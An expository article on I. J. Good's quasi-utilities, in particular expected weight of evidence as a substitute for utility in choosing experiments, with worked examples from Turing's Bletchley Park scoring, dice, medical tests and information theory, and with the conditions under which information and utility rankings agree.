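# I. J. Good's quasi-utilities and their likeness to proxy objectives in AI

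## What is a quasi-utility, and why did Good want one?

A quasi-utility is a quantity, computed from probabilities, that a person maximises in place of utility when utility is hard to estimate. The term comes from I. J. Good (1916–2009), a British statistician who worked under Alan Turing on German naval ciphers during the Second World War. Good wanted a quasi-utility for choosing experiments. An experiment's value depends on the benefits its result will eventually bring, which often nobody can quantify. It is easier to work out how strongly the result is likely to count for or against the hypothesis being tested. Good proposed choosing experiments by that measure, and said openly that it was a substitute for utility.

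### Utility, odds and weight of evidence

In decision theory, the utility of an outcome is a number that measures how much the outcome is worth to the person deciding. Because outcomes are uncertain, the standard advice is to pick the act with the highest expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average of the utilities. Suppose a doctor thinks a treatment has a 90% chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 10% chance of one worth −30. Its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6. If waiting is worth 5, the doctor should treat.

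The same rule covers experiments, at least in principle. A blood test has value because its result may change the treatment. To calculate that value, the doctor considers each possible result, the decision that would follow and the outcomes that decision could lead to, and assigns a utility to every outcome. A doctor can perhaps estimate these utilities roughly, but a physicist testing a theory whose uses are decades away has very little basis for doing so.

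The strength of evidence is a separate matter, and it needs only probabilities. Start with odds: a probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so a probability of 2/3 means odds of 2, and 9/10 means odds of 9. Write H for a hypothesis and E for a piece of evidence. The Bayes factor in favour of H is the probability of E if H is true, divided by the probability of E if H is false. Multiplying the initial odds of H by the Bayes factor gives the final odds. The weight of evidence is the logarithm of the Bayes factor:

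W(H:E) = log [ P(E|H) / P(E|not H) ]

The colon means "provided by". Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, initial log-odds plus weight of evidence equals final log-odds. Good treats this rule as basic in *Weight of Evidence* (1985). Evidence against H has negative weight.

Turing measured weight of evidence in decibans, a name he modelled on the decibel. The number of decibans is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the Bayes factor, so a factor of 10 is 10 decibans and a factor of 2 is about 3. One deciban is a factor of roughly 5/4, enough to move a probability from 50% to just under 56%. Good thought this was about the smallest weight of evidence that people can perceive.

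Turing (2015) works through an everyday example in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a wartime paper in a modern edition. A man has died, and the theory is that his heart failed. He died in bed, as do 2/3 of men who die of heart failure and 1/4 of men who die of other causes. This multiplies the odds on heart failure by 8/3, which adds 4.3 decibans. His father died of heart failure, which is true of 2/5 of the first group and 1/6 of the second, and this adds 3.8. His bedroom was on the ground floor, which is true of 1/2 of the first group and 1/20 of the second, and this adds 10. The total is 18.1 decibans, a Bayes factor of 64. If the initial odds on heart failure were 1 to 4, or about −6 decibans, the final odds are 16 to 1, or about 12 decibans.

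Turing can add the three scores because he assumes the three facts are independent, both among men who die of heart failure and among the rest. When two facts are not independent, their combined weight is still a sum, the weight of the first plus the weight of the second given the first.

### Turing's scores at Bletchley Park

When Good arrived at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, on 27 May 1941, Turing was head of Hut 8, the section that attacked the German navy's Enigma cipher machine. One of the section's methods, Banburismus, applied conditional probabilities one after another to infer the machine's likely settings, according to Significance's *How Turing and Bayes cracked the Enigma code*. The evidence came in small pieces, and the staff scored each piece and kept a running total. Sale's *Alan Turing at Bletchley Park in World War II* quotes a tribute that gives Turing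 the main credit for the scoring technique. In *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II*, Good (1979) dates Turing's unpublished contributions to statistics to 1940 or 1941.

Turing did not call the quantity weight of evidence or present it as an application of Bayes's theorem. In *A Conversation with I. J. Good* (Banks, 1996), Good remembered asking Turing one morning whether it wasn't really Bayes's theorem. Turing replied, "I suppose so." Good said the concept had been an obsession of his ever since.

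Good's own early contribution was to simplify the bookkeeping. The staff were writing scores to one decimal place, such as 3.6 decibans, and he suggested using whole numbers of half-decibans, which made most entries single digits. He told Banks that he also calculated how much expected weight of evidence the rounding would lose. The loss was small, and he reckoned that the change must have halved the labour. He measured the loss in evidence without asking what a deciban was worth to the navy.

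Turing had already done something similar on a larger scale. He judged the value of Banburismus itself by estimating its expected weight of evidence, the average weight that a procedure will yield for a hypothesis when the hypothesis is true. In the 1985 survey, Good wrote that Turing was "in effect treating weight of evidence as if it were a utility". Good was writing more than forty years later, and he does not attribute the thought to Turing. He also doesn't explain why Hut 8 couldn't use the real utility, but the reason seems clear. The benefit of reading a day's naval signals depended on what they contained and what the Admiralty could do about them, and nobody knew either in advance, whereas Hut 8 could estimate the expected weight of evidence, in decibans, before the work began.

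### The proposal in print, 1960 to 2003

By 1960 Good was giving similar advice in general terms. Good (1960), a paper on weight of evidence and "the utility of experiments", mainly seeks exact definitions for explanatory power and for corroboration, Karl Popper's term for the support a hypothesis gains by surviving tests. In the summary, Good suggests that when the relevant utilities are hard to judge, it may be reasonable to base the choice of experiment on the probability distribution of some measure of corroboration, "and especially on the expectation". He doesn't specify the measure, and weight of evidence is one of several candidates. He also starts from the whole distribution before singling out its average, a point he returned to later when he warned about variance.

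That summary doesn't use the word "quasi-utility". But Good's *Subject Index of the Good Thinking Bibliography* (2003), a guide to papers left out of his collected essays, lists the 1960 paper under weight of evidence "as a quasiutility", so he came to see the paper as an example of the idea. *I.J. Good's Shorter Publications List* (Good, 2003) also lists a correction printed in 1968, which does not overturn the paper's results.

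Good had used the word in a title by 1970, when he gave an invited lecture to the Second World Congress of the Econometric Society. A revised version came out in 1973 as "Information, Rewards, and Quasi-utilities". He presented the term to a wider audience in *46656 Varieties of Bayesians* (Good, 1971), a humorous letter to *The American Statistician*. The letter classifies Bayesians by their answers to eleven questions, and the number in its title is the number of possible combinations of answers. The sixth question concerns quasi-utilities and has three answers. A Bayesian may recognise only one kind of utility, may explicitly accept that quasi-utilities such as amounts of information or weights of evidence are worth using, or may use them "without noticing that they are substitutes for utilities".

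Good put himself in the second group and Thomas Bayes, whom he could classify only in part, in the first. In the third answer, he said that the use of quasi-utilities was as old as the words "information" and "evidence", but he thought the name was useful for "focussing the issue". It reminds statisticians that when they design an experiment to yield the most information, they have already chosen what to value.

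Another of the eleven questions is whether a Bayesian accepts what Good called Type II rationality, the advice to maximise expected utility after allowing for the effort of theorising. Good accepted it, and it bears on why he wanted quasi-utilities, although he does not draw the connection in the letter. Once that effort is counted, a rough substitute can be the rational choice even for someone who could work out the true utilities.

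Good then seems to have applied the term mainly in medicine. The *Subject Index* has entries for quasi-utility in diagnosis and in medical records. Good wrote a 1971 paper with W. I. Card on errors in diagnosis, and the index cites it both for maximising expected weight of evidence in experimental design and for comparing weight of evidence with money.

Good's 1985 survey defines a quasi-utility as "an additive substitute for utility expressed in terms of probabilities". In the printed discussion, the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld asked what he was supposed to do with weight of evidence, and whether it could determine when to stop collecting data. Good replied that one adds it to the initial log-odds, then combines the final odds with utilities to reach a decision. On when to stop, he stressed that weight of evidence is "only a quasiutility". Once there is enough of it, more brings diminishing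 returns, and how much is enough depends on the initial probability and the utilities. For example, a judge whose odds on guilt have reached a million to one will end the trial because the judge thinks further evidence would not be worth the time.

So people still need at least rough utilities at the end, even though the substitute was meant to spare them this. Good seems to have been comfortable with that. In the exchange with Seidenfeld, the quasi-utility helps people get good evidence, and they then use expected utility to make the final decision.

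Good's last statement on the subject, in *The Accumulation of Imprecise Weights of Evidence* (Good, 2003), describes quasi-utilities more broadly, as substitutes for utilities when the actual utilities are difficult to estimate. This keeps the purpose of the 1985 definition but no longer mentions additivity. Good counts weights of evidence, amounts of information and "explicativities" among the quasi-utilities. Explicativity is his numerical measure of how well a hypothesis explains some evidence, and "adhockery" is his term for the rise in explicativity when someone patches a hypothesis to fit awkward facts.

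### Why additive, and why from probabilities alone

The restriction to probabilities is partly practical, since a substitute that required utilities would not help someone who lacked them. Good also had a linguistic reason. In the 2003 paper he held that a weight of evidence, if it is to respect ordinary English, should depend on probabilities and not on utilities. Two jurors may disagree about how bad it is to convict an innocent person, and so about how much proof they require, but still agree about how strongly a fingerprint points to the accused.

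Weight of evidence is also independent of the initial probability of the hypothesis, which Good counted as a merit. A witness can report that a finding multiplies the odds by 20 without saying what the odds were beforehand, and each listener can apply that factor to their own initial odds. The measure can still be subjective, because two people who judge the probabilities that go into it differently will get different weights.

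The word "weight" is appropriate partly because weights of evidence add up, as one expects of weights in a scale. Good began by requiring that the weight of E depend only on the probability of E if H is true and its probability if H is false, and that the final probability of H depend only on this weight and the initial probability of H. The weight must then be some function of the Bayes factor. If successive weights must also add, the only possible function is the logarithm, apart from the choice of unit.

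Good wanted more than additivity from a measure of support. The increase in the probability of H also adds up over successive pieces of evidence, but he rejected it. It gives the same score, 1/4, to a move from 1/2 to 3/4 as to a move from 3/4 to certainty, although the first requires a Bayes factor of 3 and no finite factor is enough for the second.

Experiments are chosen by their average utility, so a stand-in for utility needs a meaningful average. Because weight of evidence is additive, Good thought its average more meaningful than the average Bayes factor. Turing had shown that the expected Bayes factor in favour of a false hypothesis is exactly 1. Suppose, for example, that a die is fair and the false hypothesis is that it is loaded to show a six one third of the time. A six has probability 1/6 and multiplies the odds on loading by 2. Any other number has probability 5/6 and multiplies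 them by 4/5. The average factor is 1/6 × 2 + 5/6 × 4/5 = 1, which makes it look as if rolling the die provides no evidence.

The average factor is still 1 after a hundred throws, although by then the evidence will count against loading in about 98 runs out of 100. A few runs with enormous factors keep the average at 1. The average weight of evidence for a false hypothesis, by contrast, is never above zero, and these averages add over independent throws.

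## How does one choose a test by expected weight of evidence?

To choose between tests, one works out the average weight of evidence that each would give for the true hypothesis, then compares the averages, allowing for cost. This requires the probability of every possible result under each hypothesis.

### The calculation

Good's die is either fair or loaded so that it shows a six one third of the time. Suppose someone can test it either by throwing it once or by putting it on a balance. The balance test, invented here for comparison, gives the right answer 70% of the time whichever hypothesis is true.

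One first lists the possible results of each test, with their probabilities under each hypothesis. Converting the ratio of the two probabilities to decibans gives the weight of each result.

| Test and result | Probability if loaded | Probability if fair | Weight for "loaded" (decibans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw: six | 1/3 | 1/6 | +3.01 |
| Throw: any other face | 2/3 | 5/6 | −0.97 |
| Balance: "loaded" | 0.7 | 0.3 | +3.68 |
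| Balance: "fair" | 0.3 | 0.7 | −3.68 |

One then averages the weights under each hypothesis. If the die is loaded, one throw gives on average 1/3 × 3.01 − 2/3 × 0.97 = 0.36 decibans for "loaded". If it is fair, one throw gives on average 5/6 × 0.97 − 1/6 × 3.01 = 0.31 decibans for "fair". The balance test gives on average 0.7 × 3.68 − 0.3 × 3.68 = 1.47 decibans for whichever hypothesis is true. Because these averages add over independent throws, the balance test gives as much evidence on average as about four throws if the die is loaded and about five if it is fair.

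The balance test has a higher expected weight of evidence than a single throw under both hypotheses, so it is the better choice. But suppose there is also a magnet that reacts to 20% of loaded dice and 1% of fair ones. Its expected weight for the truth is 1.86 decibans if the die is loaded and 0.79 if it is fair, so it is better than the balance only if the die is loaded. A natural way to choose between them is to average each test's two figures, weighted by the initial probabilities of the hypotheses. The magnet is then better if the probability of loading is above about 64%, so the choice of test again depends on initial probabilities.

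One can account for the resources a test uses, such as time or money, in two ways. Loredo's *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration*, a paper on planning astronomical observations, suggests subtracting them from the expected information, which requires deciding how much each unit of information is worth. Dividing the expected information by the resources used avoids that decision. If a throw takes ten seconds and the balance test takes two minutes, throwing yields about 2 decibans a minute and the balance about 0.7, so it is better to keep throwing. Division works well when a test is easy to repeat. It can mislead when the test can't be repeated, because a test that uses very few resources may rank first and still provide too little evidence to settle anything.

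### Why the average favours the truth

Choosing by this average would make little sense if evidence tended to favour false hypotheses. Turing proved that on average it doesn't. Let the possible results have probabilities p₁, p₂, … if H is true and q₁, q₂, … if H is false, and assume that none of these is zero. Result i then gives a Bayes factor of qᵢ/pᵢ against H. If H is true, the average of this factor is

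Σ pᵢ × (qᵢ/pᵢ) = Σ qᵢ = 1

By Turing's theorem, the average factor for a false hypothesis is 1. The weight of evidence is the logarithm of the factor. Because the logarithm curve bends downwards, the average of the logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average, which here is log 1 = 0. The expected weight of evidence against the truth is therefore zero or negative, and the expected weight for the truth is zero or positive. It is zero only when the test is useless because every result is equally probable under both hypotheses.

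The theorem also limits how often strong evidence can mislead. If a Bayes factor of 100 or more for the false hypothesis turned up more than 1% of the time, those cases alone would push the average above 1. Sekulovski, Marsman and Wagenmakers (2024) report in *A Good check on the Bayes factor* that statisticians had used the theorem almost exclusively to establish this bound. Good had also suggested using it to check calculations, and Sekulovski and colleagues turned that suggestion into a procedure for testing software. They simulate data under one hypothesis, compute the Bayes factors for the other, and see whether the average is close to 1. The check has a weakness when the true hypothesis is a single exact value, such as a perfectly fair coin. In their simulations with larger numbers of tosses, the average had not reached 1 even after 100,000 data sets, because it depends on enormous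 Bayes factors that hardly ever occur.

Good extended Turing's theorem to higher powers of the Bayes factor. His extension implies that the average factor for a hypothesis when it is true equals the average squared factor when it is false. For one throw of the die, both averages are 1.2.

### Divergence, entropy and Lindley's measure

Expected weight of evidence is better known today as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. In the notation above, it is Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ). The textbook section *Reference posterior distributions* traces it to Good's 1950 book, which treated the logarithm of the likelihood ratio as information for telling two hypotheses apart. Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler defined its average the following year. The divergence changes when the two distributions are swapped, so the die has one figure for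 "loaded" and another for "fair".

Expected weight of evidence is also related to Shannon entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which measures how uncertain a result is. When the rival hypothesis makes all n results equally probable, the expected weight of evidence is log n minus the entropy. A fair die has an entropy of log₂ 6 = 2.585 bits. If the other five faces of the loaded die are equally likely, its entropy is 2.466 bits. The difference is 0.119 bits, which is 0.36 decibans, as before, since a bit is 3.01 decibans.

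Good thought expected weight of evidence was more fundamental than entropy, partly because it does not change when someone splits a category of results at random. Recording only "six" or "not six" lowers the entropy of a fair die throw from 2.585 bits to 0.650 bits, but the expected weight per throw stays the same. For the same reason, expected weight applies unambiguously to continuous measurements, where the number of categories is arbitrary.

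Lindley (1956), a British statistician, proposed a different average for experiments whose object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". His measure is the expected information gain, the average fall in entropy about the unknown quantity. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, give an equivalent formula, in which θ is the unknown and y the result:

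expected information gain = average of [ log P(y|θ) − log P(y) ]

The average is taken over both θ and y, weighted by how probable they are before the experiment. P(y) is the overall probability of the result, allowing for uncertainty about θ. For the die, Lindley's measure compares each hypothesis's prediction with an average of the two predictions, weighted by the hypotheses' initial probabilities, whereas Good's measure compares the two predictions with each other.

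Lindley's measure therefore depends on the experimenter's initial beliefs. If the two hypotheses begin with equal probability, one throw has an expected information gain of 0.027 bits. If the initial probability that the die is loaded is 1%, the gain falls to 0.0012 bits, because there is little uncertainty to remove. Good's figures are 0.36 and 0.31 decibans in both cases. But Lindley's measure gives a single number for each test and can handle any number of hypotheses at once, including a continuous range such as every possible probability of throwing a six.

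Rainforth and colleagues describe expected information gain as the most commonly used objective in Bayesian experimental design. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) defines the utility of a result as the divergence between final and initial beliefs. Good would have called this divergence a "quasi-utility".

### Medical diagnosis

Good and Card (1971), in *The Diagnostic Process with Special Reference to Errors*, assume that a doctor should maximise expected utility, counting both the patient's health and various costs. In general this requires a search tree that branches at each test the doctor might order and each possible result. The doctor would have to put a utility on every end point and work backwards to the first test. Good and Card thought this too difficult in a large tree, and proposed quasi-utilities such as expected weight of evidence or "mean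 information transfer" as convenient substitutes. They also analysed how errors affect the expected value of these substitutes, and concluded that the losses can be larger than one might suppose.

*Development of the New Best Information Algorithm for a Medical Expert System* (Guo, 1993) describes such a rule in Iliad, a University of Utah program for internal medicine that suggested which question or test to pursue next. Iliad ranked each possible finding by its information content divided by its price. Laboratory tests were priced at the hospital's actual charges, questions about the patient's history at $1, and physical examination items at $2. The program evaluated each finding as if it were the last before a decision. This kept the calculation small, but Guo acknowledged that looking only one step ahead could give a worse plan than searching the whole decision tree.

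Guo compared several measures of information and found a problem with scoring a single result by the fall in entropy. If a finding raises the probability of a disease from 0.1 to 0.9, the entropy is the same before and after, so the finding scores zero. The weight of evidence for the same change is 19 decibans. Guo fixed the entropy measure by counting both the rise in uncertainty to its maximum and the fall that follows.

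In simulated cases, this modified measure produced significantly cheaper work-ups than Iliad's existing rule, which used the likelihood ratio without taking its logarithm. It also required more computation and more history and examination findings. Since Iliad priced those findings at a nominal dollar or two, part of the saving may come from the prices chosen for the program.

### Good's warning about variance

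A test with a high expected weight of evidence can still give misleading evidence. In the 1985 survey, Good advised anyone designing an experiment to look at the whole distribution of the weight of evidence, "and in particular its variance". Turing had found a way to calculate the variance when the weight is normally distributed, which is roughly true when it is the sum of many small independent pieces.

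The proof uses natural bans, which measure weight in natural logarithms (one natural ban is about 4.3 decibans). Suppose that if H is true, the weight x is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ². Knowing x is as informative about H as knowing the evidence itself, so the Bayes factor provided by x must be eˣ. The distribution of x when H is false is therefore the original curve multiplied by e⁻ˣ. This is a normal curve with the same variance, centred on μ − σ², but the area under it is e^(σ²/2 − μ). A probability distribution must have an area of 1, so σ² = 2μ.

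So when weight of evidence is measured in natural bans, its variance is twice its mean. In decibans, the standard deviation is about three times the square root of the mean. Good gave the example of a test with an expected weight of 16 decibans, a Bayes factor of 40, and a standard deviation of 12 decibans. The weight has a 1 in 6 chance of exceeding 28 decibans, a factor of about 630, and a 1 in 6 chance of falling below 4 decibans, a factor of only 2.5. The evidence has about a 9% chance of pointing the wrong way, and a 1 in 740 chance of giving a Bayes factor above 100 against the truth. Good's loaded die gives similar figures after 45 throws, with an expected weight of 16 decibans and a standard deviation of 12.6.

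W. W. Peterson, T. G. Birdsall and W. C. Fox published the same result in 1954 in connection with radar. Good found that application disturbing because a false alarm could start a war, and in 2003 he called the result "perhaps the most terrifying theorem in mathematics". But the danger shrinks as evidence accumulates, because the standard deviation of the weight of evidence grows more slowly than its mean. With an expected weight of 36 decibans, the evidence has about a 2% chance of favoring the wrong hypothesis.

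The scatter also affects how precisely one needs to calculate. *Using evidence to make decisions* (2020) reports that the weight of evidence is noisy over repeated trials, and concludes that crude estimates may be enough, since a precise figure is of little use when another trial would have given a very different one. Good's rounding to half-decibans at Bletchley Park fits this advice.

Removing all the variance would also remove the information. *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment* (Ginebra, 2007) argues that measuring the information in an experiment amounts to measuring how much its likelihood ratios vary. A test that always gives a Bayes factor of 1 has no variance and is worthless.

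The choice of test should depend on how the possible weights of evidence suit the decision. Suppose a scan of the die gives the correct verdict 5% of the time, the wrong one 0.005% of the time, and otherwise comes back blank. A verdict has a Bayes factor of 1,000, and the scan's expected weight is 1.50 decibans, slightly more than the balance test's 1.47. Someone who chose by expected weight alone would take the scan. But if the initial odds are even and the person must guess after one test, the balance test leads to the right guess 70% of the time and the scan only 52.5%. If the person must instead decide whether to accuse a gambler of cheating, and will do so only at odds of at least 500 to 1, the scan can sometimes justify an accusation but the balance test never can.

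Good compared this limitation to that of money, writing that weight of evidence, "like money, is not an exact substitute for utility". A guaranteed £100 and a one-in-ten chance of £1,000 have the same expected value, but people with different needs will choose differently between them.

Research on e-values, a recent family of evidence measures whose average is at most 1 when the hypothesis under test is true, has led to the same choice. *How e-values generalize hypothesis testing* (2024) has the statistician specify a utility for each amount of evidence, and interprets this as deciding whether to gather some evidence reliably or gamble on getting a lot. Maximising expected weight of evidence is one such decision, since it values each additional deciban equally.

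## When does the substitute agree with the true utility?

Ranking tests by information gives the same order as ranking them by utility when a person's job is to report probabilities and the pay follows a logarithmic rule. The two rankings also agree, whatever the job, when one test is just a noisier version of another. In other cases, the test that yields more information can be less useful, or useless.

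### Paying for honest probabilities

In September 1951 Good gave a lecture to the Royal Statistical Society, reprinted as *Rational Decisions* (Good, 1992). To encourage accurate probability estimates, he suggested paying forecasters based on the logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever happened, and he mentioned a connection with information theory. The employer can add a constant so that a forecast of 50% earns nothing. With logarithms to base 2, someone who put the chance of rain at 80% gains 0.68 if it rains and loses 1.32 if it stays dry.

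Suppose the forecaster believes the probability of rain is p but reports q. Leaving out the constant, the first line below is the expected payment and the second is what honesty gains over any other report:

S(q) = p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)

S(p) − S(q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] ≥ 0

The second line has the form of an expected weight of evidence for the truth, so it is never negative, and it is zero only when q = p. Simpler payments can reward a dishonest forecast. If the employer paid q when it rained and 1 − q when it stayed dry, a forecaster who believed the chance of rain was 70% would expect 0.58 from reporting 70% and 0.70 from reporting 100%.

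An honest forecaster's expected payment is p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is minus the entropy. A test that lowers the entropy by an average of a tenth of a bit therefore raises the expected payment by a tenth of a unit. If the forecaster values every extra unit of money equally, information is the true utility rather than a substitute for it.

### Bernardo's theorem

Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, began with the same difficulty as Good, that scientists rarely have a clear idea of the utility of their results. He showed that maximising expected information is a special case of maximising expected utility. In his setup, the scientist chooses which probability distribution q to report for an unknown θ, and the reward u(q, θ) depends on the report and the true value of θ.

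A later blog post, also called *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, sets out the three conditions on the reward. It must be proper, meaning that a scientist maximises its expected value only by reporting their actual beliefs. It must be local, meaning that it depends only on the probability the report gave to the true value of θ. And it must vary smoothly with the report. The reward then has to be

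u(q, θ) = A log q(θ) + B(θ)

where A is a positive constant and B can be any function of the truth. To value an experiment, one subtracts the expected reward before it from the expected reward after it. B cancels, because beliefs before an experiment are the average of the beliefs one expects to hold afterwards. What remains is A times the expected information gain, Lindley's measure.

Locality is the condition most open to dispute and, according to the post, is harder to motivate than properness. Suppose the best dose of a drug is 50 mg, and two scientists each give that dose a probability of 20%. One spreads the rest over 45 and 55 mg, the other over 5 and 500 mg. A local reward depends only on the probability given to the correct dose, so it scores the two reports equally, though a patient would prefer the first. When there are only two hypotheses, locality adds no restriction, because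 the probability of one fixes the probability of the other. Other proper rewards, such as a penalty on the squared error, then also qualify.

The theorem also supports Lindley's measure more directly than Good's. If forecasters were paid the log-odds they reported for the hypothesis that proved true, their pay would rise by the weight of evidence they passed on. A forecaster who was 70% confident in a hypothesis would expect 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 times the reported log-odds, and could raise that without limit by exaggerating. Weight of evidence is therefore a bad basis for paying the person who reports a test's result, though it can help in choosing the test.

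Sneed (1967), in *Entropy, Information, and Decision*, describes another problem for which entropy is nearly the right measure. Someone pays a fixed fee per question to find out which of several hypotheses is true, and every question has the same number of possible answers. The lowest expected cost is at least the fee times the entropy, and less than one fee above that. With eight equally likely suspects and yes-or-no questions at £10 each, the search costs £30. A clue that rules out four suspects provides one bit and saves £10.

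### Two tests for a disease

The substitute can disagree with the true utility when the person must decide something other than what to report. Suppose a patient has a disease with probability 0.1. The disease causes a loss of 100 if untreated, while treatment always cures it but causes a loss of 20. The expected loss from not treating is 100 times the probability of disease, so the doctor should treat only when that probability is above 0.2. Without a test, the doctor does not treat, and the expected loss is 10.

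Two free tests are available. Test A is positive in 99% of the sick and 50% of the healthy, and test B in 20% of the sick and 2% of the healthy. The probability of a positive A is 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.549, and the probability of disease after a positive A is 0.099/0.549 = 0.18. The same method gives the other rows.

| Result | Chance of this result | Probability of disease afterwards | Expected cost if untreated | Cost if treated | Better choice |
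|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A positive | 0.549 | 0.180 | 18.0 | 20 | Don't treat |
| A negative | 0.451 | 0.002 | 0.2 | 20 | Don't treat |
| B positive | 0.038 | 0.526 | 52.6 | 20 | Treat |
| B negative | 0.962 | 0.083 | 8.3 | 20 | Don't treat |

Test A never changes the decision, so the expected cost stays at 10 and the test is worth 0. With test B, the doctor treats after a positive result, at an average cost of 0.038 × 20 = 0.76. The test misses 80% of the sick, at an average cost of 0.1 × 0.8 × 100 = 8. The total is 8.76, so test B is worth 10 − 8.76 = 1.24.

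Both information measures favour test A. The initial entropy is 0.469 bits. After test A it is 0.681 bits if the result is positive and 0.023 if it is negative, averaging 0.384, so the expected information gain is 0.085 bits. After test B it is 0.998 or 0.413 bits, averaging 0.435, so the expected gain is 0.034 bits.

Test A also has the higher expected weight of evidence, whether the patient is sick or healthy. A positive result on A gives 2.97 decibans for disease, and a negative result gives 16.99 against. The average weight in favor of the true hypothesis is therefore 0.99 × 2.97 − 0.01 × 16.99 = 2.8 decibans if the patient is sick, and 0.5 × 16.99 − 0.5 × 2.97 = 7.0 if the patient is healthy. A positive result on B gives 10 decibans for disease and a negative result gives 0.88 against, so the corresponding averages are 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 0.88 = 1.3 and 0.98 × 0.88 − 0.02 × 10 = 0.7. Most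 of the evidence from A is evidence against disease in patients whom the doctor was not going to treat.

The result depends heavily on the initial probability of disease. If it is 0.15 instead of 0.1, a positive result on test A does justify treatment. Test A is then worth 3.38 and test B 2.06, so the test that scores higher on the information measures is also the better one. Test A becomes worth more than test B at an initial probability of about 0.13.

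### Every measure of information belongs to some decision

Entropy is one of many measures of uncertainty that a decision can generate. DeGroot, in *Changes in Utility as Information*, takes any decision problem and defines the expected information in an experiment as the expected gain in utility from seeing its result. A logarithmic payment makes this the fall in entropy. For someone who must estimate a number and pays a penalty equal to the squared error, it is the fall in variance. For someone who earns 1 for naming the true hypothesis and 0 otherwise, it is the rise in the probability of the likeliest hypothesis. These definitions rank the two medical tests differently (for the second row, sickness counts as 1 and health as 0):

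| Task | What the test improves | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report a probability for a logarithmic payment | Entropy | 0.085 bits | 0.034 bits |
| Estimate the state for a squared-error penalty | Variance | 0.0079 | 0.0072 |
| Name the likelier diagnosis | Chance of being right | 0 | 0.002 |
| Decide whether to treat | Expected cost | 0 | 1.24 |

Choosing a measure of uncertainty amounts to choosing the utilities of some decision problem. DeGroot therefore concludes that the distinction Good and others drew between measures based on utilities and measures based only on probabilities is less sharp than it looks. DeGroot also credits Good with discussing the logarithmic case in 1969, ten years before Bernardo.

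Sneed similarly concluded that Lindley's measure cannot be a general criterion for choosing experiments, but his counterexample does not work. A person wins $100 for picking the true one of five hypotheses and can run one of two experiments. The first leaves them with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the second with 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. In both, the result determines which of the first two hypotheses is more probable. The second experiment is worth more because it gives a 50% chance of winning instead of 40%. It also leaves less uncertainty, 1.96 bits compared with 2.05, so choosing by entropy gives the right experiment. Sneed mistakenly reports that the first produces the larger fall in entropy. The bottom two rows of the table support his conclusion without this mistake.

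### Good's theorem on free evidence

Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers a person's own expected utility. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence if each probability is correct relative to its own evidence. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) reconstructs the proof and traces earlier versions, including an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

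Let f(j, k) be the amount that act j contributes to expected utility through the cases in which the test gives result k. Someone who waits for the result can choose the best act for each k. Someone who decides first must choose one act for all of them. Therefore

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

With test B, treating gives a loss of 0.76 from positive results and 19.24 from negative ones, while not treating gives 2 and 8. Choosing the better act for each result gives a total loss of 0.76 + 8 = 8.76, compared with 2 + 8 = 10 for the best single act, not treating. The two totals are equal when the same act is best whatever the result, as with test A.

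The theorem guarantees only that neither test has a negative value, so it gives no reason to rank one above the other. Turing's result about expected weight of evidence has the same limitation. Good presented the two results side by side in his 1985 survey. Acquiring evidence helps on average whether one's aim is truth or utility, but the size of the benefit can be very different in the two cases.

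In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms identifies several assumptions in the proof. The observation must not affect what it measures, as it does when a film character lights a match to make sure it is dry. The person must also be certain that they will update correctly and then choose the best act. Finally, the proof uses a decision theory in which acts and states of the world are separate.

The theorem fails in evidential decision theory, which values an act partly by what doing it indicates about the world. Skyrms illustrates this with a variant of Newcomb's problem. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if she expects the player to take that box alone, and a second box visibly holds $1,000. The player may look inside the closed box before choosing. An evidential decision theorist would refuse to look, because they would expect to take both boxes afterward, and taking both would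 be a sign that the closed box is empty.

*Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem also fails for people with imprecise probabilities, under the plausible existing decision theories for them. Good proved in 1974 that one person need not expect free evidence to benefit another. For example, a doctor who knows that a patient's next test is likely to mislead may reasonably expect the patient to do worse by taking it.

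### Marschak's economic objection

The economist Jacob Marschak argued that people should choose sources of information by their expected benefits and costs. In *Economics of Information Systems* (1969), he quotes the engineer Ronald Howard's complaint about measures of information based on probability alone. By such measures, if losing all one's money on the stock market and having whale steak for dinner are equally probable, learning of either provides the same amount of information.

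Marschak calls an inquiry useless to a person if it is worth no more to them than an inquiry whose results are unrelated to the facts. An inquiry can be informative but useless in this sense, as test A is. He also shows that expected benefit can fall while the information transmitted rises.

One of Good's examples concerns messages to an investor about whether a share will rise or fall by $1 or by $10. The investor needs to know only whether to buy or sell, but a wrong order costs ten times as much when the price moves by $10, so it is better to use longer, more error-resistant codes for messages about large moves. In another example, two channels have roughly the same capacity, the maximum rate at which a channel can transmit information. One confuses "yes" and "no" about one time in six. The other always transmits "no" correctly but turns half of all "yes" messages into "no". The first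 is better if missing a "yes" would be a disaster, and the second is better if a false "yes" would be.

Delay also affects a message's value. Marschak points out that a slow, accurate message may be worth no more than a fast, inaccurate one, because decisions based on old data lose value. An entropy calculation for a single message leaves out the delay. One can add a separate penalty for it, but the right penalty again depends on the decision.

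### When one test is better for everyone

The statistician David Blackwell found a condition under which these disagreements disappear. He called one test more informative than another if, when both cost the same, it is worth at least as much to every decision-maker, whatever their initial probabilities and utilities. He proved that the first test is more informative than the second exactly when the second is a "garbling" of the first. A garbling replaces each result of the first test with a signal chosen, perhaps at random, on the basis of that result alone.

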